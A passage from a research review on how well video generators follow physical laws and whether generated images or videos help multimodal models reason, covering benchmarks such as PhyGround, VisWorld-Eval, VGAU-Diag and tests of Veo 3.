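| Wan2.2-I2V-A14B | 75.9 | 33.1 | 35.66 |
| LingBot-Video | 77.7 | 25.8 | 32.25 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 75.2 | 28.3 | 31.97 |
| CogVideoX1.5-5B | 50.0 | 17.8 | 18.81 |

When the published task scores are averaged by domain, liquid levels and floating objects score highest, at 67.7, and melting and freezing score lowest, at 19.9. Falling, thrown and colliding objects score second lowest, at 27.8. In the hardest task, floating ice melts and releases a stone. The water level should drop because the floating ice displaced enough water to support the stone's weight, while the sunken stone displaces only its own volume. All eight models scored zero on physics in this task, but Gao and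 colleagues also give a zero when a program cannot measure the change, so the scores don't prove that all eight violated Archimedes' principle.

The high scores need as much caution, because the tolerances differ greatly between tasks, and the ranking of the domains reflects these differences as well as the models' performance. Every model scored above 93 for liquid in a U-shaped tube, but a difference in level equal to a tenth of the picture's height would still earn 91% on the main measure. Water should expand by about 9% when it freezes, but the tolerance for that task gives a video with no expansion a physics score of about 96, close to MiniMax-H3's 95.6.

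The measuring program itself seems sound. Gao and colleagues ran it on 480 simple animations that obeyed the laws, and they averaged 97.5.

Measurements from two-dimensional video can still be wrong when an object moves towards or away from the camera. In *PhysQ2QBench*, Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026) calculate that a ball drifting slightly away can make a true distance ratio of 4 look like 3.67. They correct for this by estimating depth from the video. They also test the same scenes at several levels, from whether a released ball falls at all to whether two balls' falling times have the right ratio.

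Across eight generators and six families of tasks, scores for the relation between two objects were lower than scores for a single object's motion in 42 of 48 comparisons. Objects that should behave differently behaved too much alike. For example, a pendulum four times as long as its neighbour should take twice as long to swing, but a model with this fault would make the two periods nearly equal. In the median video, MiniMax-H3 kept only 17% of the difference that the physical law predicts, and Seedance 2.5 kept 33%. This would happen if a generator gave each object a typical motion, much as the bouncing-ball models blended their training examples, but the measurements cannot establish the cause.

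### Which laws people see broken

Automatic measurement needs clean scenes with objects that a program can track, but people can judge messier scenes, such as a liquid splashing over the rim of a glass. *PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings from 459 people on videos that eight generators made from 250 prompts. Raters scored each video from 1 to 5 on the two to four physical laws, out of 13, that applied to it. For liquids, they judged flow, contact with boundaries, displacement and continuity separately, because a stream can pour convincingly while the amount of liquid grows.

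The prompts state the outcome. For example, "A ball rolls across a table" becomes a prompt in which the ball reaches the edge and falls off. This makes the ratings easier to compare, but the benchmark then tests whether a model can show a known event properly, not whether it can predict one.

The models scored lowest on solid objects, averaging 2.79, followed by fluids at 3.08 and optics at 3.24. Wan2.2-A14B and Google's Veo 3.1 tied at 3.28 overall, but Wan was better with solid objects (3.23 against 3.12) and Veo was much better with fluids (3.65 against 3.18). The rankings are fairly stable. When Lin and colleagues split the raters into random halves, the two halves ranked the models in nearly the same order.

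The poor result for solid objects fits the measurements by Gao and colleagues, whose collision task had an average score of only 15. The good result for optics is less convincing. When Cui and colleagues changed the direction of a light ray, generators often failed to change its reflection or refraction to match, and optics scored lowest of any family in their test. The studies used different models and scenes, but viewers may well accept any reflection that looks roughly right, because few people could say what angle a ray should leave a mirror at.

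AI judges cannot easily replace human raters. For example, human raters gave the reflection of a rotating teapot 4.7 out of 5, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 1 because it misclassified a plausible reflection as a severe violation of optics.

### The right place and the wrong consequence

Most of these tests involve one or two events. In a longer chain, each event can look plausible while the chain goes wrong. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, built 50 such chains in the 3D program Blender and gave nine open generators the first frame and a description of the scene. The average spatial overlap with the simulated result was 0.194, and it fell to 0.043 when movement also had to happen at the right time. The generators predicted roughly where things would move, but not how one event would lead to the next.

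Li and colleagues wrote prompts that described the whole chain of events to test whether the models had merely failed to guess it. A score based on questions about the events rose from 0.193 to 0.325, but the timed overlap reached only 0.067. Exact overlap is a harsh standard because a small delay at the first contact shifts everything after it, so the team stretched and shifted the generated videos in time to get the best match. The overlap still reached only 0.104.

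The more revealing test changes one thing in the scene. If a domino is removed from the middle of a row, the dominoes before the gap should fall as before, while those after it should stay up. A model could generate a plausible video of falling dominoes with or without the gap and still be wrong about what happens when there is one. The team deleted, moved or resized an object, or changed its mass, and compared 225 pairs of videos. The generators rarely made the changes in movement that should have followed. Some pairs were almost identical despite an important change, and in others the generator also altered movement that should have stayed the same. Overlap for the movement that should have been preserved was at best about 0.25 to 0.30.

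For a robot that compares actions by their predicted outcomes, this failure matters more than a slightly wrong trajectory, because the predictions have to depend on the action.

Most failures began early. In 84% of the 90 videos examined in detail, the first error was an object that changed or vanished, or an event that never happened. The low scores are weaker evidence about whether the models can simulate cause and effect over several steps, because few videos got far enough to test this.

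### Physics that a model may represent but not draw

A network can encode the relevant physics and still produce a bad video. The earlier experiments with pretrained generators showed that a network can encode a ball's speed, and that a model that can swing a lamp may leave it frozen when it starts from a still image. Most of the benchmarks here also start from a single image, which doesn't show how fast things are already moving. That missing information probably explains some of the errors that look like ignorance of physics. In the original Physics-IQ tests, VideoPoet scored 20.3 with one frame and 29.5 with several, and Lumiere rose from 19.0 to 23.0.

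If a robot chooses actions by looking at generated outcomes, a collision shown incorrectly is a bad prediction, even if the network encodes the physics correctly. Such a robot also needs video that follows its commands, which these benchmarks do not test. If future prediction serves only as a training signal, a low score for the finished video is weak evidence of how well the robot will act.

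## When models are trained to reason with generated images: the VisWorld-Eval experiments

A generated image can get some of the physics wrong and still be useful as a sketch. For example, a person can work out how many holes a folded and punched sheet of paper will have when opened by drawing it unfolded, and the drawing only has to put the holes in the right places. A unified multimodal model can do something similar by alternating written steps with generated images, in an interleaved chain of thought.

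Tests of reasoning with generated images had given mixed results, and researchers had mostly picked their tasks without a theory of when an image should help. *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposed the "visual superiority hypothesis", which holds that generated images make a better world model than words do for some tasks grounded in the physical world. One reason is that images record position, shape and motion precisely, while words describe them vaguely or at great length. The other is that people learn much of what they know about physical change by seeing it, and can, for example, sketch the path of a thrown ball without being able to calculate a parabola.

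### Three ways to keep track of a scene

Wu and colleagues distinguish two abilities of a world model. World simulation is the ability to predict how a scene will change, given earlier observations and actions. World reconstruction is the ability to infer what a scene looks like from a new viewpoint. Given views $o_{\phi_1}, \dots, o_{\phi_n}$ from $n$ viewpoints, the model predicts another:

$$p_\theta(o_{\phi_{n+1}} \mid o_{\phi_1}, \dots, o_{\phi_n})$$

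For a mug on a table, simulation would show where it ends up after a push, and reconstruction would show it from the far side of the table.

A chain of thought can use either ability at each step. Wu and colleagues write the chain as pairs, $(r_1, o_1), \dots, (r_H, o_H)$, where $r_i$ is a written reasoning step and $o_i$ is an observation the model produces after it. In visual world modelling, $o_i$ is a generated image. In verbal world modelling, it is a written record of the state, such as coordinates or a grid of symbols. In implicit world modelling, the model produces no observation and must track the state internally. The distinction between implicit and verbal world modelling is blurry because ordinary reasoning text often describes part of the state.

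### What the theorems allow

Producing an observation makes the next reasoning step easier, but it also gives the model something else to get wrong. The first theorem expresses this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. Let $Q$ be the question, $I$ the input images and $A$ the answer. Let $p$ be the distribution of ideal chains and answers, and $p_\theta$ the model's. Then

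$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(A|Q,I)\,\|\,p_\theta(A|Q,I)\big) \le \sum_{i=1}^{H+1} E^{\text{reason}}_i + \sum_{i=1}^{H} E^{\text{world}}_i$$

$$E^{\text{reason}}_i = \mathbb{E}_p\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(r_i|R_i)\,\|\,p_\theta(r_i|R_i)\big), \qquad E^{\text{world}}_i = \mathbb{E}_p\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(o_i|\tilde R_i)\,\|\,p_\theta(o_i|\tilde R_i)\big)$$

Here $R_i$ is everything before step $i$, $\tilde R_i$ also includes $r_i$, and the last reasoning term is for the answer. The result holds because the divergence between answers cannot exceed the divergence between whole chains, which the chain rule splits into one term for each part.

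Suppose a chain has three steps and then an answer. Without images, each of the four written parts might add 0.3 to the bound, for a total of 1.2. If three images, one per step, reduce each written part to 0.1 but add 0.15 each, the total falls to 0.85. With worse images that add 0.3 each, the total is 1.3, which is worse than using no images.

The second theorem limits how much the observations can help. It uses mutual information, $\mathbb{I}(X;Y)$, the amount by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Before step $i$, let $W$ be the question and the written steps so far, $o_0$ the input images, and $O$ the observations that the model has produced. Let $s_0$ be the true state behind the input images and $S$ the true states behind $O$. Then

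$$0 \le \mathbb{I}(O; r_i \mid o_0, W) \le \min\big(\mathbb{I}(O; S),\ \mathbb{I}(r_i; s_0, S, W)\big)$$

The quantity in the middle is the reduction in uncertainty about the next reasoning step. It can exceed neither what the observations reveal about the state nor what the step depends on. If the next step is a choice between two equally likely options, even a photorealistic image can supply at most one bit of information about it. The rest of the image's detail doesn't help with that step, but the model's errors in it can still add to the second sum in the first theorem. The best observation therefore contains little beyond the information needed for the next step.

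Both theorems hold for any kind of observation, so neither shows that images work better than words. The first gives only an upper bound, so lowering the total does not guarantee fewer wrong answers. The second assumes that observations come from the true state, but a model drawing the unseen side of a room can use only the input images and what it learned in training.

A corollary poses a bigger problem for the hypothesis. If every observation fully reveals the state and the scene changes deterministically, explicit observations do not reduce uncertainty at all, because the starting state and the reasoning steps already determine everything that follows. Wu and colleagues use this to explain why images do not help with mazes. But it also applies to another of their tasks, in which a ball bounces off walls by exact reflection and the first image shows the ball, its direction and the walls.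 Images helped a great deal on that task. The gain must come from something the corollary leaves out, most likely that a network with limited size and training data cannot work out the whole path at once.

Under another bound, which concerns prior knowledge, error after fine-tuning can be larger when the new task differs more from the pretraining data, and that difference can be larger for words than for images. Wu and colleagues point out that the internet has plenty of footage of people folding paper but few detailed written accounts of how the folds move. This is plausible, but they did not measure the difference for either format.

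### Seven tasks and one model

The team collected seven tasks into a test suite called VisWorld-Eval. The first five in the table require simulation and the last two require reconstruction.

| Task | What the model has to find | Training examples | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper folding | The holes in a folded, punched sheet once it is open | 2,357 | 480 |
| Multi-hop manipulation | The layout of coloured solids after a series of written changes | 2,000 | 480 |
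| Ball tracking | The numbered hole that a bouncing ball enters first | 2,254 | 1,024 |
| Maze | A route through a five-by-five maze | 8,448 | 480 |
| Sokoban | Moves that push a box onto a target square | 7,715 | 480 |
| Cube views | How many cubes of one colour could be visible from an unseen side | 2,500 | 480 |
| Real-world spatial reasoning | Where cameras, objects and areas are, from several photographs | 10,661 | 522 |

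The experiments used BAGEL, an open unified model from ByteDance Seed, the research group where some of the team worked. AlphaNeural's *Macro Bagel*, a copy of the model's description, lists 14 billion parameters, with 7 billion active at a time. BAGEL had already been trained on sequences that mix text and images, but according to Wu and colleagues, no open model had been specifically optimised to reason that way, so they fine-tuned BAGEL separately on each task.

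The experiments also compared visual, verbal and implicit versions of the training examples. For most tasks, fixed templates produced correct reasoning steps, which Gemini 2.5 Pro then reworded. The visual version had an image of the state after the relevant steps, and the verbal version had a grid of symbols or coordinates instead. The implicit version omitted the state or, for mazes and Sokoban, replaced every coordinate with a placeholder. BAGEL learned text by predicting the next token and images by flow matching, with the image loss weighted ten times as heavily as the text loss.

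### Unfolding a sheet of paper

One training example uses a sheet divided into three rows and three columns. Someone folds the right-hand column over the middle one, folds both over the left-hand column, and punches two triangular holes through the stack, one pointing right in the middle row and one pointing left in the bottom row. The question is how many triangles will point left once the sheet is unfolded.

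The model undoes the last fold first. Opening the stack to the right mirrors each hole across the crease, so a triangle that points right produces a copy that points left. The model then records the new state as an image or as symbols and does the same for the other fold.

| | Folded | One fold undone | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | no holes | no holes | no holes |
| Middle row | right | right, left | right, left, right |
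| Bottom row | left | left, right | left, right, left |

Three triangles point left. The verbal version needs two grids at each stage, one showing where there is paper and one showing the shapes of the holes. The visual version shows both at once, along with the outline of the half-open sheet, which is hard to describe when a fold is diagonal.

The test questions are much harder, with four folds and an eight-by-eight grid. On one question, the verbal model flipped a right-pointing triangle from top to bottom and recorded it as pointing down, when it should still point right. The visual model drew the unfolding steps for that question correctly, though its text contained mistakes. Both models still answered −1 for the number of left-pointing triangles minus the number of right-pointing ones, so a matching answer is poor evidence that the steps before it were right.

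### Where images helped

BAGEL did better on paper folding, multi-hop manipulation, ball tracking and cube views when fine-tuned to generate images as it reasoned than with text alone. Wu and colleagues report a score of 57.6% for ball tracking with images, well above its text-only score. *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, AI Paper Delta's summary of the study, gives the text-only scores for the other three tasks.

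| Task | Text-only format | Text only | With images | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper folding | Implicit | 21.1% | 39.2% | 18.1 |
| Paper folding | Verbal | 27.4% | 39.2% | 11.8 |
| Multi-hop manipulation | Implicit | 40.0% | 66.6% | 26.6 |
| Cube views | Verbal | 60.2% | 76.8% | 16.6 |

The team left the verbal format out of multi-hop manipulation and ball tracking because they judged that the model could not reliably read coordinates off the image and do the arithmetic without tools. They may be right, but these two tasks, including the one with the largest gain, therefore only compare drawing the state with not recording it at all. On paper folding, which has all three formats, writing the state down accounts for about a third of the total gain, and switching from symbols to images accounts for the rest.

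Training on the task also mattered more than the choice of format. Before fine-tuning, BAGEL scored 11.2% on paper folding and 26.8% on cube views. Fine-tuning with written grids raised the cube score by 33 points, twice the gain from replacing the grids with images.

BAGEL also needed fewer training examples when they included images. The team retrained it on random subsets of 500 and 1,000 paper-folding examples, and the visual format matched the verbal one with less than a quarter as many. This fits the claim that BAGEL had already learned more about folding in images than in symbols during pretraining. However, each visual example includes several pictures as well as the text, so using fewer examples does not necessarily reduce computation.

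For cube views, the team also checked whether the intermediate views were correct. The written grids scored nearly zero, even when the team ignored colour and compared only shapes. The generated images were right more than half the time, including for stacks of size six, which were larger than any in training. Accuracy on those stacks was also about 10% better with images than with grids.

The contrast is probably less extreme than it looks. The written grids had to match the true view exactly, whereas Gemini 3 Pro judged the images and could have overlooked small errors. About half the questions asked for the view opposite one the model already had, so the correct shape was a mirror image of that view. A model that could only mirror views would score around 50%.

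The verbal model chose the right answer 60.2% of the time even though its grids were mostly wrong. Some of these answers are luck, because a grid with one misplaced cube can still give the right count and the questions have only four options. Even so, accuracy depends much less on a faithful intermediate view than the hypothesis suggests.

### Why mazes gained nothing

Generating images did not notably improve performance in mazes or Sokoban. With images, BAGEL scored 70.6% in mazes and 39.3% in Sokoban, and in mazes the implicit format did slightly better than either alternative. In a talk on the work, *World Models and Human-like Reasoning*, Wu (2026) explained that text is enough to track the state in these puzzles, and that models often encounter such states as discrete coordinates. A maze needs one pair of numbers, and Sokoban needs one pair for the player and another for the box.

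The implicit model does not output the maze coordinates, so the team tested whether they could be recovered from the network's internal activity. They trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict the hidden row and column from BAGEL's activity at each placeholder in the maze reasoning. With five rows and five columns, guessing gives 20% accuracy. The probe did no better than that on a version of BAGEL with random weights. It did better on the pretrained model, especially in the middle layers, and was almost perfect after fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuning examples never included the coordinates.

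BAGEL therefore already had the information that a drawing of the maze would have given it. This is a good explanation of why images didn't help with mazes, though a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. The team didn't run such a probe on paper folding, where images did help. If the positions of the holes were just as easy to read from the implicit model, the explanation for mazes would be much weaker.

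### Was the text baseline too weak?

Training a unified model heavily to generate images might have weakened its reasoning in words, which would exaggerate the benefit of reasoning with images. To check this, the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model that cannot generate images, on the same text-only examples for paper folding, cube views and multi-hop manipulation. The comparison with BAGEL is fair because both models were developed from the same language model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B performed about as well as BAGEL did in the text-only formats and worse than BAGEL did with images.

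When reasoning in text alone, BAGEL, which had learned to generate images, did about as well as Qwen, which had not. This suggests that the benefit came from the images in the chain of reasoning, rather than from a better general grasp of space gained by learning to generate them. The evidence is weak, though, because the two models had different training data.

Text-only reasoning might also have needed more practice than fine-tuning gave it, so the team continued with reinforcement learning on the same three tasks. The model attempted each question 16 times, and training made the reasoning behind correct answers more likely. Every format improved, but the visual format kept its lead over text, even though this training rewarded only the written steps and let image generation change little.

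Neither control shows that a much stronger text reasoner would need images. Without any training on these tasks, Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% on multi-hop manipulation and 99.3% on Sokoban, far ahead of BAGEL with images. It nearly matched BAGEL on ball tracking, at 55.3%. But it scored only 25.6% on paper folding and 52.7% on cube views, so the case for images is strongest on those two tasks. The controls also don't equalize computation, because only the visual format requires denoising images.

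### Photographs and other models

Six of the seven tasks use simple computer-made scenes. The other uses questions from MMSI-Bench about photographs of real places. To locate a potted plant, for example, BAGEL can generate the view after a left turn and, if the plant isn't in it, generate the view after a right turn.

| Relationship in question | Implicit | With images |
|---|---|---|
| Camera to object | 46.5% | 60.9% |
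| Camera to area | 37.3% | 54.4% |
| Camera to camera | 33.1% | 29.6% |
| Object to object | 31.2% | 29.5% |
| Area to area | 31.8% | 31.6% |
| Object to area | 29.1% | 25.8% |
| Overall | 34.8% | 38.4% |

The overall gain of 3.6 points could be due to chance, because with 522 questions the standard error of the difference is about three points. Images helped a lot on questions about where something lay relative to the camera, which is what turning the camera reveals. They did not help with the other four relationships, on which both formats scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Wu and colleagues attribute these poor results to BAGEL's difficulty with directions across viewpoints and to the quality of its images, which were often blurred or corrupted.

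They also did not test whether BAGEL relied on what its images showed, for instance by replacing them with wrong ones. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WM-VLM*, ran this kind of test with a different model. They cite earlier work in which removing or corrupting a model's intermediate visual states often made little difference to its answers. In their questions, the model sees a shape before and after a rotation and must work out what a new shape would look like after the same rotation. They added a small generating branch to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It produces the compressed code that the model's vision encoder would compute from an image of the rotated shape, without drawing the image itself. According to *LatentUM* (2026), turning a code into pixels and then encoding the pixels again introduces errors, which is a reason to prefer this approach.

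On flat shapes like those in training, the new model answered 87.5% of questions correctly, compared with 48.25% for Qwen fine-tuned on text alone. Removing or corrupting the generated states sharply reduced its accuracy, so in this case the model was using them. The branch had to become fairly accurate before it helped, and the gain appeared suddenly after about 25,000 training steps.

BAGEL did badly on the same questions after being fine-tuned to draw the rotated shapes. It scored 22.5% on the flat shapes, slightly below chance, and zero on the three-dimensional ones, where it produced neither images nor answers. Such a complete failure probably reflects the training recipe more than a limit on reasoning with images, but it means that success on VisWorld-Eval does not automatically carry over to a similar spatial task.

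Zha and colleagues also compared each generated state with the true one. On familiar flat shapes, their model answered 89.4% of questions correctly when its generated state was closer to the true state than to any alternative, but only 35.7% when it was not. On unfamiliar three-dimensional shapes, only 13.4% of the generated states met this criterion, yet the model answered 71.8% of questions correctly.

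## When models are simply asked to draw before answering

In the VisWorld-Eval experiments, BAGEL drew useful images only after training on thousands of worked examples that showed what to draw at each step. Most questions come without such examples, so a model has to determine which picture would help.

### A hint, a picture and an answer

In *Can Image Generation Help Visual Reasoning?*, Yu, Jing and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University and Meta tested how well this works, using a three-step process. First, a vision-language model sees the question and its images and, before answering, writes a one- or two-sentence hint describing an image that would make the question easier, such as a close-up of one part of a chart. An image generator then produces this helper image from the hint and the original images. Finally, the vision-language model receives the helper image in the same conversation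 and answers using all the images.

The team paired three open vision-language models (two sizes of Qwen3-VL, and GLM-4.6V Flash) with each of four image generators. The thirteenth pair was Gemini 3.0 Flash and the image generator Nano-Banana, both from Google. Two unified models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro-7B, did all three steps themselves. The ten tasks covered charts, visual search, puzzles, mathematics and spatial questions. The team compared each result with the same vision-language model answering directly.

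Across the 13 pairs, generating a helper image lowered mean accuracy by 3.7 points, and accuracy fell in 106 of 130 comparisons. The largest losses, 21 points on average, came on VSTAR, whose questions are about small objects in detailed photographs. Excluding both VSTAR and the one task that showed large gains, the average loss is still 3.6 points. Gemini lost the most, 6.9 points on average, even though it had the highest direct accuracy on eight of the ten tasks.

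Four of the tasks are close to what a robot needs to know:

| Task | Subject | Average change, 13 pairs | Pairs that lost accuracy | BAGEL | Janus-Pro-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERQA | Robots and their surroundings | −4.3 | 13 | −2.4 | −14.3 |
| SAT | Movement of the camera and of objects | −3.2 | 11 | −8.6 | −2.0 |
| RoboSpatial, configuration | Where things are in the scene | −4.1 | 12 | −8.9 | −11.4 |
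| RoboSpatial, compatibility | Whether an object would fit somewhere | +13.1 | 0 | +25.7 | −9.5 |

The compatibility questions are the exception, with gains of up to 23.8 points for the pairs. Yu and colleagues suggest that drawing helps here because the questions are hypothetical. To find out whether a mug would fit between two plates, a model can draw the mug there, and the drawing shows the situation in question. Drawing lowered scores on the configuration questions, which come from the same benchmark but concern the scene as it already is.

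The gains look less impressive next to the starting scores. Without a picture, the smaller Qwen3-VL answered only 45.7% of the compatibility questions correctly, which is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. Gemini, which started at 76.2%, did not improve.

### Is the picture itself to blame?

Writing a hint could distract a model even if no picture followed. To separate the hint's effect from the picture's, the team tested the larger Qwen3-VL on 191 VSTAR questions under three conditions, with the same hints in each. The model answered 60.2% correctly with the hint alone and 58.6% with a second copy of the original photograph added, so an extra image did little harm in itself. With a helper image from the generator FLUX.1-Kontext, it answered 49.7% correctly, 10.47 points below its score with the hint alone (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 16.8). The generated pictures turned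 28 right answers wrong and corrected eight.

Many hints asked for a close-up, which software can produce by cropping the original photograph. On 43 such questions, the model's accuracy was 72.1% with a cropped close-up and 51.2% with a generated one. The model answered only one more question correctly with the crop than with the hint alone, so zooming in barely helped. Redrawing the scene destroyed evidence. In one case, the generator replaced a small blue stool with a large white one.

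The same control weakens the case that pictures help with compatibility questions. Adding the generated image to the hint raised accuracy by 1.9 points on 105 questions, with a confidence interval from −5.7 to 8.6. With slightly different settings in this run, the pair scored 61.0% with the picture, compared with 70.5% in the main experiment. The control covers only one of the 13 pairs. Others had larger gains, but it is unclear whether the pictures caused them.

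When the Qwen3-VL models could choose whether to generate an image, they did so on only 2 to 12% of questions, and their accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of answering directly.

### Puzzles with a correct picture supplied

If bad pictures are the problem, correct ones should solve it. Zhu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?*, checked this with a set of tests called VGAU-Diag. It has six families of puzzle. Two are mazes and Sokoban, as in VisWorld-Eval, and the other four are:

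- **Path:** read off the letters along a winding line.
- **Onet:** connect and remove matching pairs.
- **Parking:** move vehicles aside to let one out.
- **Klotski:** slide blocks until one reaches its goal.

Each family has 100 puzzles, which the team sorted into easy, medium and hard by the length of the shortest solution. Models must give a complete solution, and a program checks whether it works. This avoids the lucky guesses that multiple-choice questions allow.

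The experimenters supplied two kinds of correct aid: the original picture with a grid and coordinates drawn over it, and the true state of the board after each move. The table shows the percentage of easy, medium and hard puzzles solved with written reasoning alone and with the correct grid. The last three models are unified models.

| Model | Maze, text only | Maze, correct grid | Sokoban, text only | Sokoban, correct grid |
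|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75 / 20 / 24 | 100 / 93 / 82 | 60 / 13 / 0 | 85 / 60 / 32 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 70 / 3 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 98 | 30 / 3 / 2 | 100 / 87 / 58 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 35 / 0 / 0 | 85 / 40 / 38 | 20 / 0 / 0 | 30 / 0 / 0 |
| LongCat-Next | 10 / 0 / 0 | 60 / 13 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 15 / 0 / 0 |
| BAGEL | 5 / 0 / 0 | 15 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that visual aids help on easy puzzles and become unreliable on harder ones. This holds for the unified models, but the grid helped Gemini and Qwen3.6-Plus more on medium and hard mazes than on easy ones, where they had less room to improve. The team also let the unified models draw their own aids, but only on easy puzzles, so the weaker benefit on harder puzzles was shown only for supplied aids. Nano Banana 2 gained 5 to 35 points in all six families by drawing its own grids, while most of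 the open unified models gained little or nothing.

Pictures of each successive state worked much worse than a single grid. GPT-5.4 solved 74% of hard mazes in text, but none when it chose one move at a time and received the correct board after each. The procedure, rather than the images, may explain this failure, because the model must commit to each move before planning the rest, and a single illegal move ends the attempt.

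The team also found that the step-by-step version, in which models draw each new state themselves, revealed the length of the shortest solution because the program ran for exactly that many rounds. Show-o2, an open unified model, solved 56.6% of easy Parking puzzles this way, but none when it had to decide when to stop. Earlier studies that used the same procedure may therefore have overstated the benefit of an interleaved chain of thought.

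An incorrect image can lower a model's accuracy more than random noise does. On easy mazes, Qwen3.6-Plus scored 70% with text alone, 60% with an image of random noise, and 15% with the grid for a different maze. It scored 83% with a grid drawn by Nano Banana 2 and 100% with a correct grid. Noise is easy to ignore, but the model may follow the route in another maze's grid.

### Choosing the picture or reading it

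The two teams disagree about the main bottleneck. Yu and colleagues examined 10 to 20 failures from each benchmark in a sample and traced 66% to a bad hint, 28% to a faulty image and 6% to the final answer. On spatial and embodied tasks, the hint often specified a generic close-up that missed the information needed. On charts and visual search, the hint was often right but the generator lost the detail. Zhu and colleagues place the main problem in visual understanding, because most open unified models still scored near zero even with correct aids. Replacing a model's own picture with a correct one brought no improvement in 36 of 48 comparisons.

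Much of this disagreement comes from what each team measured. In VGAU-Diag, the experimenters decided that a grid would help, so the models could not request the wrong picture. The failures that Yu and colleagues examined came from Qwen3-VL and Gemini, which are better at reading images than most open unified models. Strong vision-language models also improved a great deal in VGAU-Diag when given a correct grid, which suggests they can use a good picture if someone else chooses and draws it.

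The near-zero scores are also hard to interpret. If a model fails every Klotski puzzle with and without help, the puzzle may be too difficult to show whether poor drawing or poor understanding causes the failures. The labels used by Yu and colleagues mark only the first step that went wrong, and the model might still have failed if that step had gone right. When they gave the larger Qwen3-VL correct reference images, its accuracy rose by only 2.5 points on jigsaws, 5.1 on mazes and 2.1 on questions with several steps. Models probably have trouble with both drawing and understanding. Deciding what to draw requires understanding the scene, so a model that is weak at one is likely to be weak at the other.

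### Veo 3 and solutions in the form of video

Yu and colleagues tested only generators of still images. A video generator can show a solution step by step, and the best-known evidence for generation comes from video. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's video generator Veo 3 a first frame and a written instruction, without training it for the task. For a maze, the instruction was to slide a red circle along the white path to a green one. The eight-second video was the answer, and a program checked whether the circle crossed a wall.

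The Google DeepMind team analysed 18,384 videos from 62 informal tasks and seven measured ones. Veo 3 could outline objects, remove them from a pile in a physically sensible order, complete symmetrical patterns and solve mazes. The team calls this "chain-of-frames" reasoning, by analogy with the steps a language model writes out. Veo 3 solved 78% of five-by-five mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released months earlier.

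Ten attempts make a big difference. If a model solves each maze with probability $p$ per attempt, it succeeds at least once in ten with probability

$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

This equals 0.78 when $p$ is about 0.14. The true average per attempt would be higher if some mazes were easier than others, but a score of 0.78 is compatible with a model that fails most of the time. Using the answer would also require a way to tell which of the ten videos was right, which is easy for a maze but much harder for a robot's next movement.

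Google's service uses a language model to rewrite each prompt before it reaches Veo, and the team thinks this rewriter probably solved some tasks, such as Sudoku. To check the main results, they gave the images to Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own, and it could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry tasks or a robot navigation problem. When Gemini received the mazes as text characters, it did better than Veo 3 on small ones but worse on nine-by-nine ones. This fits the idea that pictures suit some problems better than words, although part of Gemini's trouble was reading the images.

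In visual analogies, where a model must apply the change shown in one pair of objects to another object, Veo 3 handled changes of colour and size. On rotations and reflections it scored below the 33% expected from guessing, which points to a systematic error. Wiedemer and colleagues argue that all their scores are lower bounds, since rewording the prompt changed accuracy on symmetry by as much as 64 points. That is a fair argument about what the model might be able to do, but this sensitivity to wording also makes the model less reliable for users who don't know the best prompt.

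### What later tests of video reasoning found

*Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined Veo 3 on 12 kinds of reasoning and concluded that it was "not yet reliable" on its own. Veo 3 managed short paths and simple rotations but failed on long routes, precise geometry and forces. When asked to manipulate a cucumber, it produced a new one instead of moving the one in the picture. An AI judge also scored six video models from 0 to 4 on 59 prompts. The best, Sora 2, averaged 1.72 overall, with 2.32 for visual stability and only 0.59 for following the instructions.

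Other tests show the same gap between smooth video and correct solutions. In *ViGoR-Bench* (2026), the generator Kling 1.6 scored 77.0% for the visual quality of the process but 1.6% for reaching the right result.

Many of these tests may have been unfair to video models because they use line drawings, which look unlike the footage the models learn from. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses realistic images for its 27 tasks, such as untying a knot, and includes only tasks that at least one leading model could solve in a trial. The score multiplies progress towards the goal by how well the video obeys the rules, so a video scores low if nothing moves or if it reaches the goal by passing through a wall. Seedance 2.0 came first with 51.0 out of 100, and Veo 3.1 scored 32.0. Describing the full solution in the prompt brought only limited gains, so much of the difficulty lies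 in generating a video that carries out the plan.

The comparison with written reasoning also seems misleading, because a language model writes one step after another, while most video generators denoise all the frames of a clip together. According to *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026), their reasoning happens mainly across the denoising steps. In the early steps, the blurred video can contain several routes through a maze at once, and the model gradually drops all but one.

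Video models rarely correct a wrong solution during this process. He et al. decoded the unfinished videos of four open models at several stages. Between any two successive stages, fewer than 1% changed from a wrong solution to a right one, while up to 24.8% changed from one wrong solution to another. *Video Models Reason Early* (2026) likewise found that the models settle on a route early, and that long mazes require several clips, each continuing from the last. In *Memento* (2026), chaining clips this way helped with a maze, where a single frame shows the whole situation, but not with tasks that depend on something the frame does not show. Robots often face such tasks, for example after putting a mug in a cupboard and closing the door.

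### Why drawing helps in some experiments and hurts in others

Whether drawing helps depends partly on whether the picture adds information. A chart or a photograph of a street already contains the evidence for the questions people ask about it, so a generated copy can only preserve or damage that evidence. After training, BAGEL gained from drawing in paper-folding and cube-view tasks, where the question concerns a state or viewpoint that the input does not show.

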